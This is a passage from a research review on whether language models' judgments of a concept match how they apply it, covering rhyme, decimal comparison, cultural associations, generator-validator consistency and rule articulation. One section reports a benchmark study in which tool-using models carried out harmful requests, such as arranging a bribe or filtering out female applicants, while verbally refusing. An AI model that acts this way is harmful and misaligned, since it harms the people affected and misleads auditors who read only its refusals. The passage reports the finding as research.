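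On this definition, GPT-4o did not understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft", unless the sound circuitry was somehow in control and still produced the wrong word. Queloz and Beckmann therefore agree with Mancoridis and colleagues about the line of poetry, but disagree about what it implies for the rest of the model's behaviour. On the potemkin definition, a single wrong application is enough to show that the model doesn't understand the concept, however good its verdicts are. Queloz and Beckmann allow that a model may understand rhyme when it judges pairs of words but not when it writes. They call the usual connection between such abilities *cross-capacity integration*, and regard its extent in any model as an open empirical question. They add in a footnote that polyphony also complicates claims about what a model as a whole believes. If a model's verdicts and applications come from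 different circuitry, anyone who calls the verdict its belief needs to justify that choice.

### Whether the architecture forces the separation

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, draws a bleaker conclusion from similar failures. Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, although it could give flawless instructions for comparing decimals. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and argues that language models describe procedures and execute them along separate pathways. In his view, this follows from the way they are built and trained, so larger models will have the same problem. He makes three claims:

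1. A model's representation of a symbol averages over the contexts in which the symbol occurs, so it never becomes a purely mathematical one.
2. The parts of the network that must produce new values can only approximate exact operations.
3. Predicting the next word gives a model no mechanism by which the instructions it has learned could guide its calculations.

The first claim fits this example, because version 9.11 of a program does come after version 9.9, and GPT-4o mentioned software versions when it made the same mistake. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because an approximate calculation can still give the exact answer if the alternatives are far enough apart. For example, 94.8 is closer to 95 than to any other whole number. Queloz and Beckmann also describe work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions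 such as which month comes six months after August. That looks like a reusable procedure, whereas Zhang expects models to fit patterns separately.

The third claim is right that training doesn't guarantee a connection, but that doesn't mean there can't be one. Once a model has written out its instructions, they become part of the text from which it predicts the next word, and can affect what it does. Zhang's own example illustrates this, since Claude Sonnet 4 correctly compared 9.90 with 9.11 while explaining the method. It could make the comparison, but the direct question didn't trigger that ability. This sounds more like dormancy or interference than an architectural impossibility.

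Zhang's geometric evidence for separate pathways relies on t-SNE, which flattens high-dimensional data into two dimensions and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Even a real gap would show only that a model represents instructions and exercises differently, since a later layer can use both. Showing that the pathways are disconnected would require altering one and finding that the other stays the same. Zhang acknowledges that t-SNE may miss relevant structure, that his experiments cover few model families, and that his theory may apply only to one type of neuron. He leaves to future work whether models trained to reason step by step have the same limits. The paper, which was still under review, documents a real kind of failure but gives little reason to think it is permanent.

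### Cultural associations that models know and don't act on

A more careful experiment suggests that knowing an association and applying it can share components and still diverge. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) used questions like this one: a festival needs someone to speak on Feng Shui and has two equally experienced candidates, one Chinese and one white American. The model can choose either person or say that either would do. The test they used counts the Chinese candidate as the right answer. To check whether the models knew the association, the researchers removed the story and asked which of the two identities was most associated with Feng Shui, with "neither" as the third option.

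Researchers tested the original and instruction-tuned versions of four models on 66 cultural items. All eight chose the related identity much more often when asked directly than when making decisions. The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 chose it in 89 per cent of direct questions and 26 per cent of decisions, a gap of 63 percentage points. The gap ranged from 22 to 63 points in the instruction-tuned versions and from 32 to 56 in the originals, so instruction tuning did not create it.

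To look for the mechanism, Floro and Benedetto measured a model's preference for treating the candidates equally:

*S* = log [*P*(either) / (*P*(first person) + *P*(second person))].

They measured how strongly the association influences the decision as the difference between *S* when one candidate had the related identity and *S* when an unrelated identity took its place. In each model they identified two or three attention heads that connect the identity with the item. Blocking this connection reduced the influence by 9 to 23.5 per cent, and none of 400 random selections of heads from the instruction-tuned models had as large an effect. Doubling or tripling the connection's strength during normal use raised the share of decisions that the test counts as correct by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

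They also calculated the same measure for the direct questions, where the association had roughly three to six times as much influence. They summarise this as models knowing three to six times more than they act on, which is misleading because a ratio of log odds is not a ratio of amounts of knowledge. The gap in the answers themselves is easier to interpret.

Blocking these heads also weakened the association's influence on answers to the direct questions, by between 5 and 42 per cent. If knowledge and decisions came from separate mechanisms, those answers should not have changed. When the researchers searched separately for heads involved in the direct questions, they mostly found the same ones. So "separate mechanisms" is too simple here, because the same components seem to contribute to both answers, and other parts of the model determine how much difference they make. Queloz and Beckmann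 can accept this, since they allow a component to belong to several circuits, but it fits badly with Zhang's two pathways.

We might also doubt that these models diverge from their own beliefs about the right choice. A model could know that Feng Shui is Chinese and still hold that the festival should treat both candidates equally. Floro and Benedetto take no position on which choice is better. But when the instruction-tuned Gemma did choose a person, it chose the related one only 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent on the direct questions, and 57.5 per cent is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A commitment to equal treatment could explain why the model refuses to choose, but not why it chooses almost at random.

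### Finding a concept inside a model

Researchers often look for knowledge inside a model with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the model's internal numbers. If a probe can tell whether two line endings rhyme 95 per cent of the time, that doesn't show that the model uses rhyme when it writes. The numbers may contain only the spelling of the words, from which the probe has learned to work out the rhyme. Or the model may represent the rhyme without any later component using it, because information can remain in the residual stream until something removes it. The representation may also affect the model's verdicts but not the lines it writes, as we would expect on a polyphonic account of divergence.

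For this reason, Queloz and Beckmann treat being able to decode a structure as only one sign of sound circuitry. To find out whether the model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku normally answers "Austin", but when they replaced its features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". So its answer depended partly on its representation of the state.

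Such interventions can mislead in both directions. A strong enough intervention may make a model use a representation that it normally ignores. If suppressing a component changes nothing, another component may have compensated. In one experiment on GPT-2, researchers suppressed a head that supplies the right name at the end of a sentence, and other heads in later layers compensated. Chen and colleagues searched the same model 20 times for a small circuit that could do a task alone, and found several that barely overlapped. Queloz and Beckmann warn against the *localisation fallacy*, which is to find one sound circuit for a task, see that it is inactive in some case, and conclude that the model is handling that case without understanding.

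### What the polyphonic view predicts

The potemkin view explains why a test that works for people may not work for models, but it explains little about what happens inside a model that fails. The polyphonic view makes predictions about this. If a model rejects its own bad rhymes because of circuitry that is dormant or outweighed when it writes, then strengthening that circuitry during writing should improve the rhymes without any new information about rhyme. The improvement should extend to kinds of poem that the researchers didn't use to find the circuitry. It should also be possible to damage the model's writing much more than its judgments, or the reverse. Failures with different causes should respond to different kinds of help, so giving the model room to work through a task should improve some applications of a concept but not others.

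Experiments so far support parts of this view. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study by Venhoff and colleagues, who found that a model without training in step-by-step reasoning already contained the patterns of activity for planning, checking and backtracking. When a simple classifier chose which pattern to trigger next, the model closed most of the performance gap with a fully trained reasoning model. But the classifier had to learn when each pattern was appropriate, so it supplied some of the missing ability.

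The polyphonic view could be used to explain away any failure. A network has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and a researcher who knows the right answers may always be able to find a few heads that happen to favour them. Rai and colleagues' results offer some reassurance, because the same procedure often achieved little on arithmetic. It raised Pythia's accuracy in multiplication from 14 to 35 per cent, but Llama 3's accuracy in addition only rose from 82 to 84 per cent. GPT-2 XL, which could close four brackets once the researchers strengthened the right heads, stayed at 0 per cent in addition.

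## Whether models reject their own applications

Queloz and Beckmann suppose that models use separate mechanisms to write and to judge. The simplest way to test this is to show a model something it has written and ask whether it is correct. GPT-4o's denial that "out" rhymes with "soft" came from such a test. It is easy to count how often a model rejects its own work but much harder to say what the count measures.

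### Generator and validator

The usual terms come from Li and colleagues, who ran their tests in June 2023. They call a model the *generator* when it produces an answer and the *validator* when it judges whether an answer is correct. *Generator-validator consistency* is the percentage of cases in which the two agree.

If a test only asked a model a question, showed it its own answer in a new prompt, and counted how often it said the answer was correct, a model that always said "yes" would score 100 per cent. Li and colleagues prevent this by adding a random choice to each test, in one of two places.

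Some tasks instruct the generator, at random, to give either a right answer or a wrong one. The validator is consistent if it accepts an answer that was meant to be right or rejects one that was meant to be wrong. For example, one task starts with 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and asks the model to change one number on the left so that the total is 52. Suppose it offers 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, which is 61, and the validator rejects this. The rejection is inconsistent if the model was told to reach 52, but consistent if it was told to miss 52. Because the instruction is random, a validator that always says "yes" scores about 50 per cent.

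In other tasks, the validator chooses between two texts in random order, such as "The economy is bad" and the model's funnier version of it. The random order prevents a model from doing well by always choosing the first option, but this is a weaker test, because a model can choose its own joke over a plain sentence without judging the joke to be funny.

These are some of the results, as percentages:

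| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 89.6 | 95.3 | 79.9 |
| Rewriting in a given style | 92.6 | 94.3 | 74.6 |
| Addition and subtraction | 67.7 | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Changing an equation | 66.0 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| Writing in character | 79.6 | 52.0 | 49.0 |

Guessing would score 50, so the researchers could learn almost nothing from GPT-4's verdicts on its in-character writing about what it had been trying to write. In one example from this task, a model has to write as an advocate of gun control about the benefits of the Second Amendment. It praises the right to bear arms, then correctly judges that a supporter of the amendment is more likely to have written the text. The model might have misunderstood what writing in character means, or it might have had to choose between two conflicting instructions.

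### What a rejection rate can show

Suppose that 20 per cent of the items a model generates are wrong, and that its verdicts are wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of whether the item is right. It then rejects 90 per cent of the wrong items and 10 per cent of the right ones, so its rejection rate is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

Eight of these 26 percentage points are rejections of good answers. Even if the model never generated a wrong answer, it would still reject 10 per cent of its answers. That is close to the 11 per cent conflict rate in the incoherence test by Mancoridis and colleagues, so noise in the verdicts could account for much of that rate.

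More generally, if the generator is wrong with probability *w* and the judge with probability *e*, the rejection rate is *e* + *w*(1 − 2*e*). Different combinations of errors can produce the same rate. For example, the rate is 26 per cent if either the generator or the judge is wrong 26 per cent of the time and the other is never wrong. Researchers can tell these cases apart with an answer key.

An answer key doesn't distinguish slips from divergence, though. Imagine two models that each write one ABAB poem for each of 100 prompts. The first has a 20 per cent chance of getting the rhyme scheme wrong on every prompt. The second always gets it wrong on the same 20 prompts and right on the rest. If each model then has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging any of its own poems, we would expect each to reject 26 per cent of them. But if they write ten poems for every prompt, the first model will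 get all ten wrong for a given prompt only about once in ten million times, while the second will do so for 20 of the 100 prompts.

Besides repeating the same blank and trying other poems and wordings, researchers should have the model judge each result several times, each time in a new conversation. If a judge's errors are independent, the majority of nine verdicts on the same poem will be wrong less than once in a thousand times. If the majority keeps coming out wrong, the model's mistake is stable rather than random. Researchers should also mix in good and bad examples from other sources to see whether the model's verdicts depend on the example.

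A divergence would show up as a kind of case in which the model usually applies the concept one way but usually judges that it should be applied the other way. Repeating an identical prompt adds no information if the model always picks its most probable word, because it will give the same answer every time.

### Training on agreement

Training a model to agree with itself could also make it more accurate. With the error rates above, the model accepts 74 of every 100 items it produces, of which 72 are right and 2 are wrong. About 97 per cent of the accepted items are therefore correct, compared with 80 per cent of all items, so a model that learns from the items it accepts learns from better examples.

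Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B on its own consistent pairs of answers and verdicts, used the improved model to generate new pairs, and repeated the process. Consistency rose from 60 to about 93 per cent. The quality of the model's answers improved by around 15 per cent and the accuracy of its verdicts by around 6 per cent, although the researchers never told it which answers were correct. Consistency also improved for writing styles that weren't in the training data.

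This works only if the judge makes different mistakes from the generator. The poet who believes haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern accepts every 5-8-5 haiku he writes, and training on them would reinforce the mistake.

### Comparing whole rankings

A model's preferences also include answers that it is unlikely to give. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, therefore compare the generator and the validator over a whole set of candidate answers. For each candidate, they calculate the log-odds that the generator would produce it and the log-odds that the validator would say "yes" to it:

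generator score = log [*p*(answer) / (1 − *p*(answer))],

validator score = log [*p*(yes) / *p*(no)].

Their measure is the correlation between the two scores. In one example, the small model Gemma-2-2B classifies a poodle as a mammal but gives "mammal" a low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of". The correlation for this model was 0.76 when naming the wider category that something belongs to, and 0.58 when finding a synonym that fits a sentence.

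The training method, also called RankAlign, takes two candidates at a time and adjusts the model so that the validator ranks them in the same order as the generator. It raised the correlation by 0.32 on average across tasks and models. For categories, the correlation reached 0.94, the accuracy of the generator's preferences barely changed, and the validator became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

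For synonyms, the correlation rose to 0.77 but the generator's accuracy fell from 77.7 to 51.1 per cent. Before training, the model's average score for ranking correct synonyms was equivalent to placing each one fifth or sixth among all possible words. Afterwards, it was equivalent to placing each one about 5,000th. The training targeted only the validator's answers, so its effect on the generator suggests that the two share much of the network. When the generator was trained to follow the validator instead, its accuracy on categories rose from 83.7 to 90.2 per cent, but the correlation on synonyms fell to 0.47.

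A perfect correlation is also not necessarily desirable, because a low generator score may only mean that a word is rare. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a good validator accepts both, but we would expect a model to name helium more often. The correlation can therefore be poor even if the model never produces anything it would reject.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency in a way that allows for this. Suppose a model treats a certain set of answers to a question as valid. It is consistent if its validator accepts exactly those answers and its generator gives all of them, and no others, a probability above zero. Those probabilities can be very unequal.

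No language model strictly meets this condition, because language models give every string of words at least a tiny probability. A model may also be unsure which answers are valid. The researchers therefore work out how an ideally consistent but uncertain agent would behave. Let *p*(valid) be the agent's confidence that an answer is valid. To give that answer when someone asks for a correct one, the agent must consider it valid and also pick it from among the valid answers:

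*p*(given as right) = *p*(valid) × *a*,

where *a* is the average chance of picking it if it is valid. When someone asks for an incorrect answer, the agent must consider it invalid and then pick it:

*p*(given as wrong) = (1 − *p*(valid)) × *b*.

Dividing one equation by the other gives

*p*(valid) / (1 − *p*(valid)) = [*p*(given as right) / *p*(given as wrong)] × (*b* / *a*).

If an answer's familiarity affects both choices equally, *b*/*a* is about 1 and we can ignore it. Here is an invented example for the question about noble gases:

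| Answer | Given as right | Given as wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.4 | 0.004 | 100 |
| Oganesson | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Hydrogen | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Hydrogen has a higher raw probability than oganesson, although hydrogen isn't a noble gas. Helium and oganesson score equally well on the ratios, and hydrogen scores much worse.

Correcting for frequency removed part of the apparent gap between generator and validator before any training. In one case, Gemma 2 had to turn a sentence about boots into an email with at least ten placeholders. The generator gave high scores to short emails that had too few placeholders and that the validator rejected, and the correlation between the generator's and validator's scores was −0.24. Subtracting how probable each email is without the prompt raised the correlation to 0.64. But the same correction lowered the correlation for Python programs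 from 0.34 to 0.22.

The researchers then trained models to make the corrected generator scores follow the validator's ranking, a method they call FLORA. In the table below, the first number is the percentage chance that the generator scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, and the number in brackets is the correlation with the validator. The FLORA results are for the better of its two versions.

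| Task and model | Before | Trained on labelled answers only | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Gemma 2 | 78.2 (0.36) | 74.4 (0.30) | 85.1 (0.63) |
| Python, Gemma 4 | 72.9 (0.22) | 84.5 (0.29) | 94.2 (0.76) |
| Python, Qwen 3.5 | 65.7 (0.30) | 94.1 (0.56) | 88.9 (0.69) |
| Naming members of a category, Gemma 2 | 81.2 (0.48) | 88.1 (0.64) | 92.5 (0.74) |

Accuracy usually rose with consistency, and the validator's accuracy didn't fall. But FLORA also learned from labels marking which answers were correct, so we can't credit all of the improvement to consistency. For Qwen 3.5, training on the labelled answers alone produced a more accurate generator that agreed less with its validator. The researchers also chose tasks in which the validator was better than the generator, where following the validator is most likely to help.

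These results do not show whether the models stopped writing things they would reject. The tests used fixed sets of answers, many of them from other models, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show any improvement in the single answer a model would give. A model could get better at ranking unlikely answers and still rank a word like "soft" first.

### Speakers and judges

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compare writing and judging in *pragmatics*, which concerns what is appropriate to say in a given context. They tested models as speakers, which had to produce something appropriate, and as listeners, which had to judge whether something was appropriate. There were three tasks:

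- **False assumptions.** If someone asks how old the current king of France is, a good reply points out that there isn't one. The models had to challenge false assumptions in German prompts about politics, or judge whether a reply had done so.
- **Choice of words.** We say "the sun" and not "a sun" because everyone knows there is only one. The models had to choose between words such as "the" and "a" in short German stories, or judge whether a sentence was appropriate.
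- **Deduction.** The models had to complete a conclusion with a colour so that it followed from the premises, or judge whether a conclusion followed.

The researchers conclude that many models are better listeners than speakers. Guessing explains some of this difference, because listeners in the first task chose from three labels and would be right a third of the time by chance. Mistral-7B challenged 2 per cent of the false assumptions in one dataset as a speaker and scored 33 per cent as a listener.

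In the deduction task, speakers had to name a colour, while listeners only had to say "true" or "false". The small Llama model scored 3 per cent as a speaker and 51 per cent as a listener, which is about chance for a true-or-false answer. Of the 14 models, only GPT-5 did much better than chance as a listener, and it scored 100 per cent in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5 per cent as a listener because it rarely gave its verdict in a form that the researchers' program could read.

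Word choice is a fairer comparison, because models had two options in both roles. GPT-4o chose the right word 67 per cent of the time and judged 92 per cent of the sentences correctly, and for Mistral-7B the figures were 60 and 96 per cent. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word, but judged only 86 and 82 per cent of the sentences correctly.

The models' mistakes as speakers were also systematic. Many models chose "a" almost every time the context required it. When it required "the", they often did no better than chance, although they were nearly perfect as listeners. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that models have a default preference for "a", perhaps because the stories contain it.

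This default could also explain a strange result for GPT-4o. It chose the right word for 64 per cent of the items that it judged correctly and for all of those that it judged incorrectly. Items that require "a" are easy to answer for a model that defaults to "a", but they can be harder to judge.

A model that consistently prefers "a" where it judges "a" to be inappropriate comes close to applying a concept one way and believing it should be applied another way. The models judged sentences the researchers had supplied, not their own, but there were only two options, so the sentence with the wrong word is the one a mistaken speaker would have produced. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had asked for the judgments in more than one way.

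GPT-4o's results with false assumptions are quite different. In the dataset where Mistral-7B did badly, GPT-4o challenged the false assumption in 97 per cent of the items that it later judged correctly, but in only 3 per cent of those that it misjudged. Its answers and judgments failed together, as they would if it had not detected that the assumption was false.

### Grammar in probabilities and in answers

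Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers can read off the probabilities that a model gives to "is" and "are" as the next word, without making it write anything, or they can quote the opening to the model and ask it which word is likely to come next.

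Hu and Levy compared the answers that six models of the time gave to prompts with the probabilities the models assigned. They used three kinds of prompt and tasks that ranged from predicting a word to choosing the better of two sentences. The answers often differed from the probabilities, which were usually at least as accurate. The more a question differed from plain prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that failing such a question doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

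Only some of the prompts asked for a belief about correct use rather than a prediction. For example, some asked whether "Every child have studied" is a good sentence of English.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* extends the comparison to 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages, all testing whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject. The study measures how often the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, then subtracts how often it picks that sentence when asked which is correct.

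In the seven languages with the most text online, the gap for Google's Gemma 3 before instruction training falls from 0.473 in the 1-billion-parameter version to 0.070 in the 27-billion-parameter version. After instruction training, it falls from 0.228 to 0.038. At least in these languages, the largest versions can nearly always identify the correct sentence if they assign it the higher probability.

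The smallest model's gap of 0.473 is not strong evidence of divergence. Even if the model had always assigned the right sentence the higher probability, it would have answered only 52.7 per cent of the questions correctly, which is close to guessing. It was reliably disposed to apply the rule, but its verdicts were too unreliable to show that it rejected the rule. To find a divergence, we would need to look for particular constructions in which the model's probabilities consistently favour one sentence and its verdicts the other.

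The gap can also disappear without the model's answers improving. Averaged over all 101 languages, instruction training lowered the accuracy of Gemma 4's answers from 84.4 to 82.3 per cent and the accuracy of its probabilities from 85.6 to 76.1 per cent. This left a gap of −0.062, which means that its answers were more accurate than its probabilities. In English, for example, the model no longer gave "Many details remain to be worked out" a higher probability than "Many details remains to be worked out". In languages with very little text online, the gap for Gemma 3 is small at every model size because its probabilities are not much better than chance.

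### Wording, agreeableness and thinking time

A model can appear to reject its own application of a concept when only the wording has changed. In one example in *RankAlign*, Gemma-2-2B's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", but it answers "no" when asked whether it thinks olives are fruit. A person might do the same, using the botanical sense of "fruit" in the first case and the culinary sense in the second. If the model accepted "An olive is a kind of fruit" as true, the conflict would be between two senses of "fruit", not between how it applies a concept and how it believes the concept should be applied.

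If a model tends to accept whatever it checks, it will accept nearly all of its own bad rhymes, which hides any divergence between how it applies the concept and how it believes the concept should be applied. A tendency to reject makes the divergence look larger than it is. The random choices in Li and colleagues' tests stop these biases from raising the score, but they can't show how the model would have judged without the bias. As with a model's responses to corrections, we need to compare good cases with bad ones. If a model rejects 60 per cent of its bad applications and 55 per cent of its good ones, its rejections mostly reflect a general tendency to reject.

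The two roles may also give a model different amounts of time to think. A model that has to write a haiku at once but can count syllables before judging it may reject the haiku for an error it had no chance to catch while writing. A fair test gives the generator and the validator the same amount of time to think, and ideally tries several amounts.

More thinking need not bring a model's words and actions together, though. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked models which values their advice should encourage in a given situation, and then had them write the advice with or without reasoning first. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between the stated values and the advice, and random labels would score about 0.3, reasoning changed the results as follows:

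| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning reduced agreement in three of the four models. Using another set of prompts to check and rewrite the finished advice worked better than using them to correct the reasoning.

### Saying one thing and doing another

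The full test has 4,941 situations in which someone needs advice and covers ten values, including benevolence, security and achievement. GPT-4o often said that its advice should encourage benevolence, but the match between what it said and what its advice expressed was close to the random baseline. These results could be read as showing that models misapply their own values.

GPT-4o may understand what benevolent advice would be and give more weight to something else, so that result doesn't show that it has one idea of benevolence when it talks about the value and another when it gives advice. The scoring also treats advice that never touches on a value as neutral towards it, so a model that endorses benevolence and then gives practical advice about a train timetable counts as departing from its values. Another language model decided which values the advice expressed, and its judgments agreed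 well, but not perfectly, with those of human judges. To find out whether the model's use of the concept differs from its beliefs about it, we would have to ask it to write benevolent advice and then see whether it denied that the result was benevolent.

Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, found a more serious mismatch in models that can use software tools. They gave 30 models harmful requests, such as filtering out female job applicants, along with ordinary office tools that could carry them out. In 16,822 cases, a model used a tool in a way that could have had a real effect. In 8.57 per cent of these cases, as judged by another model, it took the harmful action while refusing or objecting to the request. Qwen3-14B, for instance, tried to arrange a bribe while objecting that bribery is illegal.

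The exact rate is uncertain. One of the researchers checked a sample of the Portuguese cases and found that only two thirds of those the judge had put in this category belonged there, and that the judge had also missed some. The rate also varied widely between models. Llama 4 Scout combined an objection with a harmful action in half of its 272 cases, while several models never did so.

An auditor who read only the refusals would miss all of these actions. But Qwen3-14B seems to have applied the concept of illegality correctly, since it identified the bribe as illegal. Its action conflicts with a rule about what one should do, not with a belief about what counts as illegal. A thief can likewise understand what theft is and still knowingly steal. GPT-4o's poem is different because the model presented it as an ABAB poem, so it was a failed attempt to apply that concept.

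Another result suggests that many of the harmful actions depend on something other than the models' concepts. When Bonás and colleagues removed the instructions to consider ethics and refuse harmful requests, the rate of harmful actions rose from 2.76 to 13.64 per cent. The models probably understood bribery and discrimination just as well without those instructions. A model's motives, or whatever functions as motives in it, can change what it does while its concepts stay the same. Researchers can check for this by asking the model to classify an action before it acts, and then changing the goal they give it. If the classification stays the same while the action changes, the concept is not the source of the mismatch.

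## Whether a model trained on examples can state the rule it follows

A model learns a concept such as rhyme from an enormous body of text, so nobody knows exactly which rule it follows when it applies the concept. Researchers can compare its definition with a dictionary's, but not with the rule it actually follows. To make that comparison possible, they can choose a simple rule, show a model examples until its answers follow the rule, and then ask it what the rule is. The last step tests *articulation*, which means stating in words the rule that one's own classifications follow.

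### Rules with a known answer

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, built ArticulateRules, a set of tests with 29 kinds of rule, such as "starts with the word *W*". A typical input is five unrelated words, and its label is "True" if it fits the rule and "False" if it doesn't. The model reads a few dozen labelled inputs, then either labels a new one or states the rule.

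Several statements may fit the ordinary inputs equally well, so the researchers also use *adversarial* inputs, which they alter to distinguish a rule from similar ones. They might misspell the key word, translate it or change the number of words. The table shows four inputs from a test of the rule "contains the word 'card'", with two wrong statements for comparison.

| Input | Label | Contains the word "card" | Contains the letters c-a-r-d | Has five words, including "card" |
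|---|---|---|---|---|
| stick iron card differ foot | True | True | True | True |
| cardinal unit many allow stand | False | False | True | False |
| simple famous carte run truck | False | False | False | False |
| felt card continent | True | True | True | False |

Only the intended rule gets all four right. But the same test also labels the sentence *The input contains the word "card".* as "False", though most readers would say it does contain the word. The labelling program probably looks for "card" without punctuation attached, so even the official statement of the rule doesn't quite match the labels.

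Sherburn and colleagues accept any statement that describes a model's labels on a wide range of ordinary and adversarial inputs, even if it isn't the rule they intended. They never needed this allowance, because in the hundreds of statements they read, the model gave either the intended rule or one that the examples it was shown contradicted. They admit that testing can't exclude every alternative rule, which is the same problem that quus raises. A model might follow the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and nobody would notice without trying the made-up word.

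For each model, the researchers took the three rules it classified best. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Labelling ordinary inputs | Labelling adversarial inputs | Choosing between two statements | Stating the rule freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 99 | 90 | 45 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 72 |

GPT-3 applied its best rules almost as well as GPT-4 but could hardly ever state them. GPT-4 stated the rule correctly in 69 of 96 attempts across three rules, and it was right every time on at least one of them. Sherburn and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 still fails on around 30 per cent of rules, but that figure is the share of attempts that failed. The three rules were the ones GPT-4 classified best, so it might well do worse on the other 26.

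GPT-4's success doesn't show that it knows how it classifies, either. The labelled examples were still in the prompt when it stated the rule, so it could have worked the rule out from them, just as a person who had never labelled anything could.

### Perfect labels and wrong explanations

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow the rules more reliably. They kept ten rules that it applied to ordinary inputs without mistakes, and trained it further on adversarial inputs until it scored over 90 per cent on both kinds. When they asked this model to state the rules in its own words, it failed all 200 times.

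They next trained it on correct statements of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still never stated seven of the ten rules correctly. It did best on rules requiring two words in alphabetical order, which it stated correctly 40 per cent of the time.

For example, one rule was "contains the word 'broke'". The model wrote that "broke" is in position 4 of the input and is not capitalised. It had identified the right word but added conditions that it didn't apply when labelling inputs. Under that rule, "broke lamp river stone cup" should be "False", because "broke" comes first. But the fine-tuned model had labelled inputs for this kind of rule perfectly, including adversarial ones, so we would expect it to answer "True".

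These statements are false, but most are weak evidence of divergence. A model that cannot find the right description may produce a different wrong one each time, without any stable belief that its labels are incorrect. The choice between two statements is stronger evidence. For the rule "does not start with the word *W*", the fine-tuned model labelled every test input correctly but chose the correct description only 8 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model consistently preferred the wrong description.

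The model's initial score may reflect trouble with the question rather than ignorance of the rule. After the researchers trained the model to choose descriptions for other rules, its score on this one rose to 73 per cent. That training could have taught it how to answer such questions, but could not have taught it this rule. Sherburn and colleagues also point out that a model might choose whichever description most resembles the inputs.

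The labels are also in doubt, because the fine-tuned model may follow a more complicated rule than the one the researchers wanted it to state. When they left one kind of alteration out of training and tested the model on it, accuracy sometimes fell sharply. With asterisks added around words as formatting, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent for only three of the ten rules. The researchers also suggest that fine-tuning might attach a new classifier near the end of the network, where the mechanisms that produce explanations can't use it. They didn't test this, but it would resemble the separation that Lindsey and colleagues suspected between how Claude adds and how it says it adds.

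### Facts that no single example contains

In the tests described so far, the model could read labelled examples while it stated the rule. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of separate documents, each giving the distance between a known city and an unknown one with a name like "City 50337". No document identified the unknown city. They then asked the model which city it was, with no distances in the prompt and no room for written reasoning.

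The model named the right city 56 per cent of the time. It could also use the answer, for example to tell a typical local food from those of neighbouring countries. All the known cities in training were at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown one, so the model could not succeed just by naming a close neighbour.

General knowledge can't explain this result, because the code names were random. If training had attached City 50337 to Tokyo, a model that learned from it would have to change its answer. The researchers also checked how often a model gave the right answer for one name when they asked about another, and it did so much less often than when they asked about the matching name.

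In another task, the researchers gave 19 arithmetic functions random six-letter names and trained the model only to predict their outputs. For instance, it might learn that a function returns 6 for 19 and 7 for 21. The model could then write a definition of most of the simple functions, such as dividing by three and rounding down. It had more trouble with functions that combine multiplication and addition, but it could define functions with large constants, such as *x* + 883.

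The clearest failure came when the functions had no names. Each training document used one of two functions, such as *x* − 1 and 3*x*, and gave three inputs with their outputs. After training, GPT-3.5 reproduced the mixture of functions almost perfectly. But it did poorly when asked to pick the two functions from a list of five, although it still beat the researchers' baseline. The model had learned to apply the functions but had only part of the corresponding belief about what they were. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a name may give a model somewhere to store what it learns. A name also makes it clear what the question is about.

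One model can be better than another at stating a rule without being better at following it. GPT-4 answered questions about the hidden facts better than GPT-3.5 in all four tasks that both were given, but in three of them it was no better at the training task itself. If stating a rule were just a by-product of following it, we would expect the two to improve together.

A model may also state a rule correctly but apply it badly. GPT-3.5's distance estimates were off by an average of 283 kilometres for distant cities, but they got worse for cities closer than those in its training. A model could therefore correctly say that City 50337 is Paris and still badly misjudge its distance from Brussels. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 had trouble producing distances shorter than any it had seen. If so, it had formed the belief but failed to use it.

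These models had to describe a city or a function. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues instead tested whether models can describe their own trained behaviour. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), the result shows that models can infer the behaviour they are being trained to display. A correct description is evidence that training on examples affects what a model says as well as what it does, but we still need to know whether the model could have guessed it.

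### Training a model to explain its labels

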